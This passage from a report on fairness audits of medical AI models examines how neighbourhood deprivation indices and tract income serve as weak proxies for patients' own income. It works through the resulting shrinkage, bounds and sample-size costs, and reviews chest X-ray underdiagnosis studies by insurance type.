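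That comparison has two weaknesses. ReADI also has new weights and updated definitions of low education and income inequality, so the missing standardisation does not explain every difference. The team also averaged the Wisconsin scores to tract level, which the Wisconsin index's makers advise against. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the Wisconsin makers produced one of the indices and Petterson and Phillips helped create the rival SDI.

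An auditor needs to know which version of the ADI was used, as well as who produced it. In July 2023 Wisconsin released version 4, which smooths out random errors in the census estimates but does not standardise the inputs. Petterson found that about a fifth of block groups moved by ten percentile points or more.

### Own income and neighbourhood income

Even a well-built index describes a neighbourhood, not each person living in it. In *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested how closely area income matches household income, using the answers of about 3.47 million US adults to a 2008 census survey. They checked whether each person's household income was above the US median, then did the same for the median income of the person's tract and county. Household income correlated with tract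 income at 0.232 and with county income at 0.157.

The next table shows how all the people were distributed. The four tract percentages add up to 100, as do the four county percentages.

| Own household income | Lower-income tract | Higher-income tract | Lower-income county | Higher-income county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below US median | 32% | 21% | 31% | 22% |
| Above US median | 17% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

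Classifying people by tract income puts 38% in the wrong group (21% plus 17%), compared with 42% for county income and about 50% for a coin toss.

Splitting personal and tract incomes at the median makes them appear to match somewhat less well than they do. A person just above the median who lives in a tract just below it counts as an error, just as a very rich person in a very poor tract does. The split also lowers the correlation. If personal and tract incomes both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.232 after the split would correspond to about 0.36 before it, which is still weak.

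Two-thirds of poor people lived in the half of tracts with more poverty, but only about one in seven residents of those tracts was poor. An auditor who labelled every resident of those tracts "low income" would be testing the model on a group of mostly non-poor people.

Some individual characteristics match neighbourhood measures even less well. The correlation between a person's own unemployment and their tract's unemployment rate was 0.048, since most people have jobs even where unemployment is high. Moss and colleagues recommend household income over employment or occupation when a study needs an area-level proxy.

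The study also tracked deaths over seven years. People with above-median household incomes had 68% lower odds of dying (the number who died divided by the number who survived) than other people, an odds ratio of 0.318. The odds were 22% lower for people in above-median-income tracts (0.782) and 20% lower for people in above-median-income counties (0.803). A researcher who had only tract income would have seen a much smaller difference between rich and poor.

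The contrast is probably exaggerated, though. The models adjusted for the county's population, but the paper reports no adjustment for age. Retired people tend to have lower incomes and are much more likely to die within seven years, so some of the apparent effect of personal income must be due to age. Tract income depends less on a resident's age. Unemployed people appeared to have only about a third of the odds of dying (0.356), which is hard to believe as an effect of unemployment but would make sense if they were younger.

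The published tract results for poverty and college education, 1.005 and 0.994, may not be comparable with the income figure. Their confidence intervals are less than a tenth as wide, which suggests that they give the effect of a single percentage point of poverty or education, not the difference between a high and a low tract. If so, the poverty result does not show that tract poverty is useless, even though it is closer than the income figure to 1, which means no difference.

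### Predicting diagnoses and deaths

Limburg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about neighbourhood measures after testing eight area indices in a census-linked study of more than 2.8 million patients. The correlations between area and personal measures were between 0.11 and 0.33, similar to those in the earlier study. But Limburg and colleagues mainly examined which measures best predict who has high blood pressure, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, and who dies.

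For each index, the team compared patients in the most deprived fifth of areas with those in the least deprived fifth, adjusting for age, gender, race, ethnicity and rurality. The area measures generally predicted the three diagnoses better than the personal ones did, and the two versions of the ADI were among the best. A patient's own education and poverty were better predictors of death. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure* (2026) concludes that the best measure depends on the outcome.

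All the measures worked less well outside the cities. In small towns and rural areas, the Wisconsin ADI did not predict high blood pressure. For kidney disease, patients in areas it rated as more deprived appeared slightly healthier, though this could have been chance. The standardised version did best of the measures there, as one would expect if low house prices make ordinary rural areas look deprived on the Wisconsin ADI.

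Block groups had no marked advantage over tracts, so a hospital that can supply only tract codes loses little when predicting illness, provided it uses an index that works at tract level.

Moss and Limburg can both be right because a measure can predict disease without revealing a patient's income. Suppose personal poverty and neighbourhood deprivation each correlate at 0.15 with diabetes and at 0.30 with each other. If the neighbourhood score were only a stand-in for personal poverty, its correlation with diabetes would be 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045. The rest of the 0.15 must come from other things that vary with the neighbourhood, such as residents' education, savings, food, air or access to a doctor. Both studies found that personal measures were stronger for deaths, the only outcome they share.

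Two features of the Limburg data may have favoured the area measures over the personal ones. First, a diagnosis is recorded only after a patient sees a doctor, so undiagnosed high blood pressure among poor people would make personal poverty look less harmful than it is. Second, some of the personal data were old. Patients answered the census survey at any time from 2005 to 2022, while the diagnoses were from 2019 to 2021 and the neighbourhood figures from 2016 to 2020. Someone who was poor when surveyed in 2006 might no longer have been poor by 2020.

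More recent work suggests using both personal and area measures where possible. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, studied nine chronic conditions in All of Us, a US research programme that collects health records and survey answers from volunteers. Income and education generally captured most of the useful information in a much longer set of questions about people's lives. Including both kinds of measure improved many of the predictions, and the pattern varied by disease.

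Usable answers were scarce even in All of Us, a programme designed to collect them. Of its 633,547 participants, 259,189 had filled in the survey on social determinants, but only 54,697, under 9% of all participants, had survey answers usable for the comparison. The study also required data on income and education, at least three years of health records, and answers to at least 60% of the questions in each domain. These rules probably excluded many people who seldom see a doctor, including some of the poorest. Still, a hospital deciding what to ask its patients could reasonably start with income and education.

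A separate All of Us analysis of 171,614 people, described by the medical reference service epocrates, found that living in a deprived neighbourhood contributed more than any other social factor to asthma, coronary heart disease and chronic kidney disease. It also found that loneliness stood out as a factor in breast and prostate cancer.

### Comparing scores with patients' own reports of hardship

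Neighbourhood scores can also be used to guess which patients are short of money, food or secure housing. Bryere, Pornet and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices*, tested this on 9,598 people who attended health check-ups in north-west France. They counted people as deprived if they met at least two of four criteria: having no diploma, being unemployed, having trouble paying for basic needs, or receiving free supplementary health cover for people on low incomes. About one in ten met this definition.

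The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen deprived person lives in a neighbourhood with a worse index score than a randomly chosen person who is not deprived does. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect index 1. Five of the seven indices scored about 0.7, one scored 0.65 and the worst scored 0.53. The indices were better at identifying people who received the free health cover than people without a diploma.

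An index with an AUC of 0.7 still misclassifies many people. The British Townsend index, one of the best of the seven, placed 51% of deprived people in the most deprived fifth of areas, but also 20% of everyone else. Because deprived people were a minority, they made up only about 23% of the sample in those areas. Bryere and colleagues conclude that the indices capture deprivation but not affluence. Their evidence about affluence is weak, because the group they classed as not deprived ranged from the modestly paid to the rich.

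The results were worse in a US study of community health centres, which mainly treat people on low incomes. In *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks*, Bensken, McGrath and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 1,330,201 adults who had visited a health centre in 2021. Only 18.4% had recently been screened for social risks such as hunger or unstable housing, and a quarter of those screened reported at least one such risk.

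The screened patients were not a random sample. Screening was more common among women than men, among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than white patients, and among patients who preferred a language other than English or were on Medicare or Medicaid. Health centres were less likely to screen uninsured patients and those below the poverty line, although both groups reported more problems when screened. The share of patients with a recent screening also varied between health systems, from almost none at one to 95% at another.

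Among the screened patients, the neighbourhood scores were no better than guessing at identifying who had a social risk. The AUC was 0.47 for the ADI, 0.49 for the SDI and 0.48 for the Material Community Deprivation Index. The SDI classified 68% of patients correctly, the best of the three, but the assumption that no patient had a social risk would have been correct for 75%.

Differences between the patients probably explain much of the gap with France. More than half of the health-centre patients were at or below the poverty line, so an index had less variation to detect. The centres also used different questionnaires, so a patient could count as having a social risk at one centre but not at another. A hospital that serves both rich and poor districts might get better results, but the low figures are a strong reason not to use a score to decide which clinic patients need help.

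Telzak, Levano and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants*, studied 45,279 patients in the Bronx, New York, of whom 18.5% reported at least one social need. They classed a census tract as "high need" if at least 19.3% of its screened patients reported a need. The SDI and the SVI each had a sensitivity of about 54%, which here is the share of high-need tracts that the index placed in the most deprived third, not the share of patients with needs whom it identified.

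The paper also gives the number of patients in each third, so readers can calculate the figures for people. In the table, a "flagged" tract is one in the most deprived third.

| Index | High-need tracts flagged | Patients with needs who lived in a flagged tract | Share of patients in flagged tracts who had a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI | 53.5% | 38% | 23.2% |
| SVI | 53.5% | 43% | 22.6% |
| ADI | 18.6% | 25% | 16.0% |

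At the patient level, the SDI and SVI missed more than half of the people with needs, and more than three-quarters of the patients in the tracts they flagged had reported no need. Both indices were still somewhat informative. For example, 12.4% of patients in the least deprived third of tracts by SDI reported a need, about half the rate in the most deprived third.

Patients in the ADI's most deprived third reported fewer needs (16.0%) than those in its least deprived third (17.6%), the reverse of the expected order. The study appears to have used the Wisconsin rankings, averaged from block groups to tracts. Averaging may have added some error, but critics of the index would also predict this reversal in a city where poor tenants often live near very expensive homes.

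## Theory: what a proxy does to a measured fairness gap

Neighbourhood measures put many patients in the wrong income group, so the gap between poor and rich areas is usually different from the gap between poor and better-off patients. Under one simple assumption, the area gap understates the patient gap by an amount the auditor can calculate. If the assumption fails, the area gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and the auditor often cannot tell which from the audit's own data.

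### When only the patient's own income matters

Suppose a model misses disease in 20% of sick low-income patients (those with a household income at or below the US median) and 10% of sick higher-income patients, wherever they live. The auditor does not know anyone's income, so they compare patients from lower-income and higher-income census tracts.

Both kinds of tract contain both kinds of patient, so the miss rate in each is a weighted average:

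miss rate in an area = low-income share × 20% + higher-income share × 10%

The two shares add up to one, so the miss rate is 10% plus 10 points times the low-income share. Subtracting one area's rate from the other's removes the 10% they have in common and leaves:

measured gap = true gap × (low-income share in poorer areas − low-income share in richer areas)

In the census survey figures from Moss and colleagues, 49 of every 100 adults lived in lower-income tracts, and 32 of those 49 had low incomes (65%). The other 51 lived in higher-income tracts, and 21 of them had low incomes (41%). The difference between these shares is 0.24, so a true gap of 10 points in the model's miss rates would be measured as 2.4 points, with rates of 16.5% in lower-income tracts and 14.1% in higher-income ones.

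The table repeats the calculation for counties and for two other characteristics, with areas split at the national median for each measure.

| Patient's own circumstances | Area measure | Share in disadvantaged areas | Share in other areas | A true gap of 10 points reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low household income | tract income | 65% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Low household income | county income | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
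| No four-year college degree | tract education | 83% | 64% | 1.9 |
| Below the poverty line | tract poverty | 14% | 6% | 0.8 |

The poverty figure is rough because it comes from small percentages that the survey team had rounded. The same arithmetic applies to deprivation scores. In the Bronx study by Telzak and colleagues, the share of patients with a social need differed by 10.8 percentage points between the most and least deprived thirds of tracts. If a model's rate of missed disease were 10 points higher in patients with needs than in those without, comparing those two thirds would show a gap of about 1.1 points.

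Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, derive an equivalent result from the misclassified patients. Under the same assumption, the error in the measured gap is at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of the higher-income share of the group labelled poor and the low-income share of the group labelled rich. For tracts these shares are 35% and 41%, so the audit loses 7.6 of the 10 points. Zhu and colleagues advise trusting a proxy only if it is accurate and the true gap is small. The second condition is a problem for auditors, whose main purpose is to find large gaps.

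### How many more patients the audit needs

The chance error in a gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so detecting a gap one quarter the size takes about 16 times as many patients. The multiple is about 17 for tracts (1 ÷ 0.24²) and 40 for counties (1 ÷ 0.16²), provided the groups stay similar in size and the miss rates vary by similar amounts.

An auditor who knows patients' incomes needs about 200 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor using tracts needs about 3,500, and one using counties about 8,000. If one patient in five is sick, the test set must grow from 2,000 patients to 35,000 with tracts or 80,000 with counties.

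An auditor who knows the shares can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by 0.24, but this also magnifies the chance error. With 200 sick patients in each group, the 2.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. Dividing both by 0.24 gives a gap of 10 points with a margin of about 29, which is too imprecise to be useful.

Small groups cause trouble even without a proxy. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on artificial patients whose true disparities they knew because they had created them. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and gave each patient 15 characteristics, including income, insurance and area deprivation. For each characteristic they worked out the smallest gap that the audit could be expected to detect:

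smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ sick patients in the smallest group)

The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, and the 0.3 is an assumed rate. The calculation includes only sick patients because it concerns the share of them that the model identifies.

| Characteristic | Sick patients in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Average gap found | Diseases with a significant gap |
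|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 7 | 67 points | 54 points | 16 of 16 |
| Income | 12 | 52 points | 51 points | 16 of 16 |
| Insurance | 39 | 29 points | 51 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 15 points | 3 points | 0 of 16 |

The audit found no significant gap by age, but it could not reliably have detected one below 33 points, so this is not evidence that the model treated age groups equally. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every result. Their formula gives only an approximate minimum. The gaps by area deprivation were significant in all 16 diseases despite being smaller than that minimum, probably because the significance test used patients from every group, not only the smallest group.

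The benchmark derives income and area deprivation from one hidden socioeconomic score, which probably makes them much more closely correlated than they are in real life. The large gap by area deprivation is therefore also not evidence that neighbourhood scores work well in real audits.

Using tracts as a proxy raises the smallest detectable gap further. With 200 sick patients in each group, the formula gives a minimum of about 13 points. If the groups are lower-income and higher-income tracts, the true gap by patients' own income would have to be about 53 points to produce a 13-point gap between the tract groups.

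### Why the shares must come from patients with disease

The figures from Moss and colleagues describe all adults, but the underdiagnosis rate covers only patients with the disease, so the low-income share in the formula must be the share among those patients.

Suppose the disease affects 20% of low-income people and 10% of others in every tract. Low-income patients then make up 79% of the sick in lower-income tracts and 58% in higher-income tracts. The difference between these shares is 0.21 instead of 0.24, so the true 10-point gap is 2.1 points when measured by tract.

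The correction can also overstate the gap. Suppose the disease affects 20% of low-income people in lower-income tracts and 10% of everyone else, perhaps because poverty and polluted air together do more damage than either does alone. Among the sick, the low-income share is then 79% in lower-income tracts and 41% in other tracts. The model still misses 20% of sick low-income people and 10% of other sick people, but comparing tracts shrinks this 10-point gap to 3.8 points. An auditor who divided 3.8 by 0.24, the difference in low-income share among all adults, would report a gap of nearly 16 points.

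An audit of false positive rates needs the shares among healthy patients. In both cases, the shares should come from the hospital's own patients, who may differ a lot from the national population.

### When the place itself affects errors

The shrinkage formula assumes that a model treats two patients with the same income alike, wherever they live. This may well be untrue. A district hospital may have an older scanner that produces images unlike those in the training data. Doctors in one area may refer patients late, when disease is easy to see, while doctors in another refer them early. The measured gap then has two parts:

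measured gap = income effect × difference in low-income share + place effect

The income effect is how much more disease the model misses in low-income patients than in their higher-income neighbours. The place effect is how much more it misses in lower-income tracts than in higher-income tracts among patients with the same income. The next table applies the tract shares to three invented models. A positive gap means the model does worse on low-income patients or in lower-income tracts.

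| What affects errors | Low income, poorer tract | Low income, richer tract | Higher income, poorer tract | Higher income, richer tract | Gap by own income | Gap by tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Place only | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 15% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 8.8 | −2.6 |

If only place matters, the tract audit measures a gap of 10 points, but low-income patients as a group are just 2.4 points worse off, and no worse off than higher-income patients in the same tract. If income and place have opposite effects, the audit shows the model doing slightly better for patients from lower-income tracts, even though it misses about twice as much disease in low-income patients. This could happen if the poorer tracts surround a teaching hospital whose scanners supplied the training images.

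The ecological fallacy is treating a difference between places as a difference between people. In the place-only case, a hospital that concluded the model fails poor people might collect more training data from low-income patients across the city, even though the local scanner was the problem.

Lending researchers have studied this problem more than medical researchers have, because US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for many kinds of loan. Regulators have guessed it from surnames and addresses, and one such analysis supported a $98 million settlement with a car-loan company. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) examined in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why these guesses tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

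One of their examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. In the richer neighbourhood, 70% of applicants belong to the advantaged group and 30% to the disadvantaged group. The poorer neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a true gap of 40 points. Labelling every applicant with their neighbourhood's majority group raises the measured gap to 100 points.

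In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group by 10 points within each neighbourhood. The group is still 10 points behind overall, because most of its members live where approvals are rare. When the proxy is used, the measured gap is 46 points.

Chen and colleagues then tested the method on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They assigned applicants to a racial group if that group's share of the census tract exceeded a cut-off, and left out everyone else. This overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere.

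Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% worsened the exaggeration and increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off did better only because two errors happened to offset each other, which Chen and colleagues warn against expecting elsewhere. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the method could err in either direction.

They also propose a weighted method that counts each person partly in both groups. A patient from a tract where 65% of people have low incomes would count as 0.65 of a low-income patient and 0.35 of a higher-income one. This method measures the gap correctly if neighbours with different incomes have the same error rates. It returns the true gap of 2.4 points in the place-only example, but only 0.6 points in the income-only example, because it ignores any difference between neighbours. In the mortgage data, it understated the gaps for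 Black and Hispanic applicants because lenders in most tracts approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

### Bounds on a gap that nobody can observe

An auditor who uses census tracts as a proxy for income has hospital records that show which patients the model missed and where they live, and census data that show how many low-income people live in each tract. Neither source shows whether the missed patients are the low-income ones. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that such data are generally consistent with many different true gaps, even with unlimited numbers of patients, unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the results. Linking individual patients to their own census answers avoids the problem because the linked file shows both each patient's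 income and whether the model missed them.

The data can still rule out some values of the gap. In any area, the number of missed patients with low incomes cannot exceed the area's total number of missed patients or its total number of low-income patients. It also cannot be so small that the other missed patients outnumber the area's higher-income patients. The gap is highest when low-income patients account for as many misses as these limits allow, and lowest when higher-income patients do. Walston and colleagues' worst-case formula for a hidden subgroup rests on the same reasoning.

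Take 1,000 sick patients distributed like the adults in the census survey, and the model that misses 20% of low-income and 10% of higher-income patients:

| | Poorer tracts | Richer tracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income sick patients | 320 | 210 | 530 |
| Higher-income sick patients | 170 | 300 | 470 |
| Patients the model missed | 81 | 72 | 153 |

All 153 missed patients could have low incomes, since there are enough low-income patients in both areas. The model would then miss 29% of low-income patients (153 ÷ 530) and no others. All 153 could also have higher incomes, in which case the model would miss 33% of higher-income patients (153 ÷ 470) and no low-income ones. The true gap therefore lies between −33 and +29 points. In this example it is +10 points, but the auditor cannot even tell which group the model misses more often.

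Better proxies narrow the range, but they have to be very good. In the next table, the model is the same and the areas are more segregated by income, with equal numbers of sick patients in each area.

| Low-income share of the sick in each area | Measured gap | Possible true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 41% | 2.4 | −33 to +29 |
| 95% and 5% | 9.0 | −1 to +19 |
| 98% and 2% | 9.6 | +6 to +14 |

(The row for 65% and 41% uses the slightly unequal numbers above.) An auditor could narrow the range somewhat by treating each tract separately, since some tracts are almost entirely rich or poor. But these calculations also assume that the auditor knows the low-income share among the sick. Census tables give only the share among all residents, so the real range is wider.

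Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges for mortgages. They used the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race, and every range contained the true gap but also zero. Adding income to county hardly narrowed the range.

They got clearer results from a medical example, a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. They tested the formula on data from 4,891 patients, using genetic variants as a proxy for race, and measured how often it correctly recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. The variants are related to race and also help predict the dose, and both properties narrow the range. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds showed that the formula recommended one to a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. The bounds did not show whether it did better for white or Black patients, even after the team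 added data on patients' other medicines.

An auditor who makes more assumptions can get a narrower range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses the weighted estimate as a lower limit for the gap and another estimate as an upper limit, provided certain relationships hold in the data. With only two areas, the upper limit is the measured gap divided by the difference in shares.

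For a measured tract gap of 2.4 points, these limits are 0.6 and 10. The true gap is 10 if only patients' income affects errors, 0.6 if only the place does, and somewhere in between if both affect errors in the same direction. In the example where they affect errors in opposite directions, the method would give a range from about −11 to −0.6, but the true gap is +8.8.

The range from 0.6 to 10 is much more useful than the one from −33 to +29, but the improvement comes entirely from an assumption about how the model treats neighbours and neighbourhoods, and that assumption cannot be tested with tract data alone.

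### Several weak proxies, or a few true answers

Zhu and colleagues warn about single proxies but argue that three weak ones can be enough. They also prefer weak proxies for privacy reasons, because an accurate guess at someone's race or income is itself intrusive.

One method uses how often the proxies agree. Suppose three measures each sort patients into "poor" and "not poor" with some mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, the measures agree more often than chance only because all three partly track real poverty. The auditor can then use the frequency of each pattern of agreement to estimate how accurate the measures are and how many patients are poor, without knowing anyone's true income. The auditor uses these estimates to correct the measured gap.

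Each measure must do better than guessing, and among people with the same true status, the three measures' errors must be independent and occur at the same rates. Errors in neighbourhood measures tend to be related because tract income, tract poverty and the Area Deprivation Index all depend on the patient's address and the same census survey. A surgeon living in a poor tract, for example, is likely to be misclassified by all three. Combining tract income with insurance type and occupation would be better, but the errors would still be related. "Low-income" covers a wide range, and the poorest people in it are more likely both to have Medicaid and to live in the poorest tracts.

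The experiments show how much the correction depends on the independence condition. In a dataset of criminal defendants, three programs predicted race from people's names with an average accuracy of 69%. Using these predictions directly gave an estimate of the sensitivity gap that was off by 49% to 60% of its true size, depending on the model being audited. One version of the correction reduced the error to between 6% and 29%. In a set of face photographs, the researchers added random mistakes designed to satisfy the independence condition. Although the predictions were only 58% accurate, the correction cut the error in the sensitivity gap from 78% to 11% or less.

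The correction can also increase the error when the proxy is already fairly accurate. For photographs where the proxy was 82% accurate, the uncorrected gap in how often the model predicted a smile was off by 7%. One version of the correction raised this error to 21%, while another lowered it to 5%.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a proxy can mislead someone choosing between models. In the defendant data, when race was guessed from names, one model appeared to have a smaller racial gap than another, but its gap was actually larger. Under the simple shrinkage formula, the order could not reverse, because both gaps would shrink by the same factor. So the guessing errors were related to the models' predictions, or chance played a part.

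A hospital is probably better off asking some patients about their income than collecting more proxies. The sample-size figures above imply that one sick patient with a known income provides as much information about the gap as about 17 with only a known tract. A survey of 400 sick patients, half of them with low incomes, has about the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap as tract data on 7,000, and it needs no assumption about the effect of place.

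A smaller survey can still help interpret the tract data, but not very precisely. If the hospital surveys 100 sick patients from each kind of tract and finds low-income shares of 65% and 41%, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.11 to 0.38. A measured gap of 2.4 points would then correspond to a true gap of between 6 and 23 points, even if the shrinkage formula holds exactly. The survey would also roughly indicate whether the model does worse on low-income patients than on their neighbours, which is one of the conditions for the narrower bounds.

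The patients who reply have to resemble those who don't, just as linked patients have to resemble unlinked ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that relying on volunteers introduces sampling bias, which more replies will not fix.

### Looking for the cause in the wrong columns

When an audit finds a gap, the KAISEN procedure includes a diagnostic that is meant to help distinguish a fault in the model from errors in the recorded diagnoses. The auditor names the input columns through which social disadvantage might be reaching the model. The diagnostic replaces a disadvantaged group's values in those columns with values typical of a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether predictions and recorded diagnoses disagree unusually often in the disadvantaged group.

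With the right columns and only one cause, the diagnostic was correct in all 144 test cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model caused the disparity. It missed the cause every time, reporting no material disparity in 36 cases and attributing the disparity to the recorded diagnoses in the other 12. Nothing in its output indicated a problem.

The 12 wrong explanations could do more damage than the 36 false all-clears, because a hospital that acted on them would clean up its records while the faulty model stayed in use. The diagnostic also did poorly when both causes were present, because it can give only one answer. In the 48 such cases, its answer was the model in 21 and the records in 27.

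These were artificial patients, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real audits go wrong. Real audits are harder in at least one respect, because the diagnostic compares each case with a matched set of patients with no built-in disparity, which a hospital cannot generate as Roy and colleagues did. They recommend that auditors choose the columns before starting, justify the choice from medical knowledge and publish it with the result.

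## Audits of imaging models by insurance, income and education

Few audits of imaging models have had data on each patient's own insurance type, income or education, which would save auditors from having to guess it from an address. In *Benchmarking bias*, Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) call for audits by a wider range of social factors, but their own example audits of a chest X-ray model and a mammography model compared patients only by sex, age and race because they lacked data on some of the other factors. Audits that do include patients' social circumstances mostly use insurance type, and much of that work relies on X-rays from one hospital in Boston.

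### The 2021 audit of chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started this line of work with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They asked whether a model that screens chest X-rays would wrongly label patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. They had triage in mind, where software decides whose images a doctor sees first. Patients labeled healthy go to the back of the queue, while those given the wrong disease label still see a clinician, who may correct the mistake.

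The team used three public collections, separately and combined.

| Collection | Images | Patients | Insurance and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 65,079 | for most images |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 64,740 | no |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | no |
| All three | 707,626 | 160,624 | no |

The paper gives 129,819 patients for the combined set, a total that excludes the NIH patients. All the insurance results come from MIMIC-CXR.

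The model was DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image-recognition network already trained on photographs of everyday objects. The team shrank each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and trained the network to predict a list of labels, including diseases such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding", which meant that none of the listed diseases was present. The network was given the images but not the patients' characteristics. For MIMIC-CXR, the team trained it on 298,137 images, tuned it on 37,300 and tested it on 36,421, with no patient in more than one set. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

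The team used the same threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize the F1 score. They measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate for "no finding", the share of X-rays showing disease that the model wrongly labeled as having no finding.

In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for patients on Medicaid than for patients in the "other" insurance category. It was also higher for women, for Black and Hispanic patients and for people under 20. The paper shows the rates by insurance in a chart without exact values, so the order of the groups is clearer than the size of the gap.

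Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare out of the chart because it is closely tied to age. Among images with a known insurance type, 46% belonged to Medicare patients, 9% to Medicaid patients and 45% to "other", which at that time combined private insurance with self-pay. If the model misses as much disease in uninsured patients as in Medicaid patients, counting the uninsured in "other" makes the gap between Medicaid and "other" smaller than the gap between Medicaid and private insurance.

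Patients who belonged to two under-served groups tended to fare even worse. The model missed disease most often in under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, and more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The smallest groups did not consistently have the worst results, and the team excluded groups of 15 or fewer. But under-20s account for only 2.2% of the images, or about 800 in the test set, so their rates by insurance type are based on few patients.

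The published confidence intervals come from the differences between five trained versions of the network, all tested on the same images, so they measure how much the results depend on the random starting point, not how much they would change with different patients. MIMIC-CXR also has nearly six images per patient on average, and one very ill person with dozens of X-rays can sway the rate of a small group. Resampling whole patients with the bootstrap would estimate the uncertainty better.

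Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (false alarms about healthy X-rays). Blurry images or random mistakes would tend to raise both rates, so the team concluded that the model was selectively labelling patients in these groups as healthy.

In the NIH images, by contrast, underdiagnosis was highest in men and in people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including small groups and the hospital's practice of admitting people because they have an illness its researchers are studying. The main result also reversed under a different measure. Among patients whom the model cleared, women and young people were less likely to be sick. Fewer young patients had any disease, so those the model cleared were more likely to be healthy, even though the model was more likely to miss disease in young patients who had it.

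### The X-rays without insurance records

About 100,000 of the MIMIC-CXR images, or 27%, had no insurance type or race attached. The team used them for training but could not include them in comparisons by those attributes. The team reports that the hospital collected these data only for intensive-care patients, but also that the images without them came from people who went only to the emergency department. The second explanation fits the hospital database better, since its insurance field covers every admission. The X-rays in the insurance comparison therefore come mostly from people ill enough to be admitted at some point.

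The loss also makes the Medicaid group small. If the test set resembled the whole collection, about 26,600 of its images had a recorded insurance type, and about 2,400 of those were from Medicaid patients. At the average number of images per person, those 2,400 came from roughly 400 people, only some of whom had any disease.

Leaving out emergency patients could bias the comparison as well as weaken it, because X-ray models tend to miss the most disease in these patients. In a test described by Heming and colleagues, four such models caught less disease and raised fewer false alarms in emergency patients than in others. They caught more disease and raised more false alarms in inpatients and intensive-care patients.

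Suppose a model misses disease in 20% of the sick patients a hospital admits and 40% of those it sends home, regardless of insurance. If the hospital admits 50% of sick patients on Medicaid and 80% of those with other insurance, the model's overall miss rate is 30% for Medicaid patients and 24% for the others. An audit of only admitted patients would find a miss rate of 20% in both groups and report no gap.

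The bias could also go the other way. A hospital may admit a homeless man with mild pneumonia because he has nowhere to recover, but send home a man with the same X-ray who has housing. Faint, easily missed cases would then be more common among the admitted Medicaid patients, which would exaggerate the gap.

Images with no insurance recorded still have disease labels, so an auditor can calculate the underdiagnosis rate for all of them together, though not by insurance type. If that rate is close to the rate for the other images, selection bias is less of a worry. If it is much higher, including the missing patients could easily change the results by insurance.

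### The dispute over what caused the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argue that the study could not establish whether the models were biased, because several features of the data could produce or hide the same gaps.

One of these is that some groups have more disease than others. In CheXpert, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% from Black women under 40. Suppose a Black woman's X-ray looks fairly clean, and that X-rays like it are five times as common among healthy women as among sick ones. A well-calibrated model that can estimate her age from the image would put her chance of being healthy at about 33% if she is over 40 and 57% if she is younger. With a threshold of 50%, it would label her sick if she is over 40 and healthy if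 she is younger.

Such a model will miss more disease in younger women and raise more false alarms about older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The pattern is evidence against random error, but applying a single threshold to groups with different disease rates explains it just as well.

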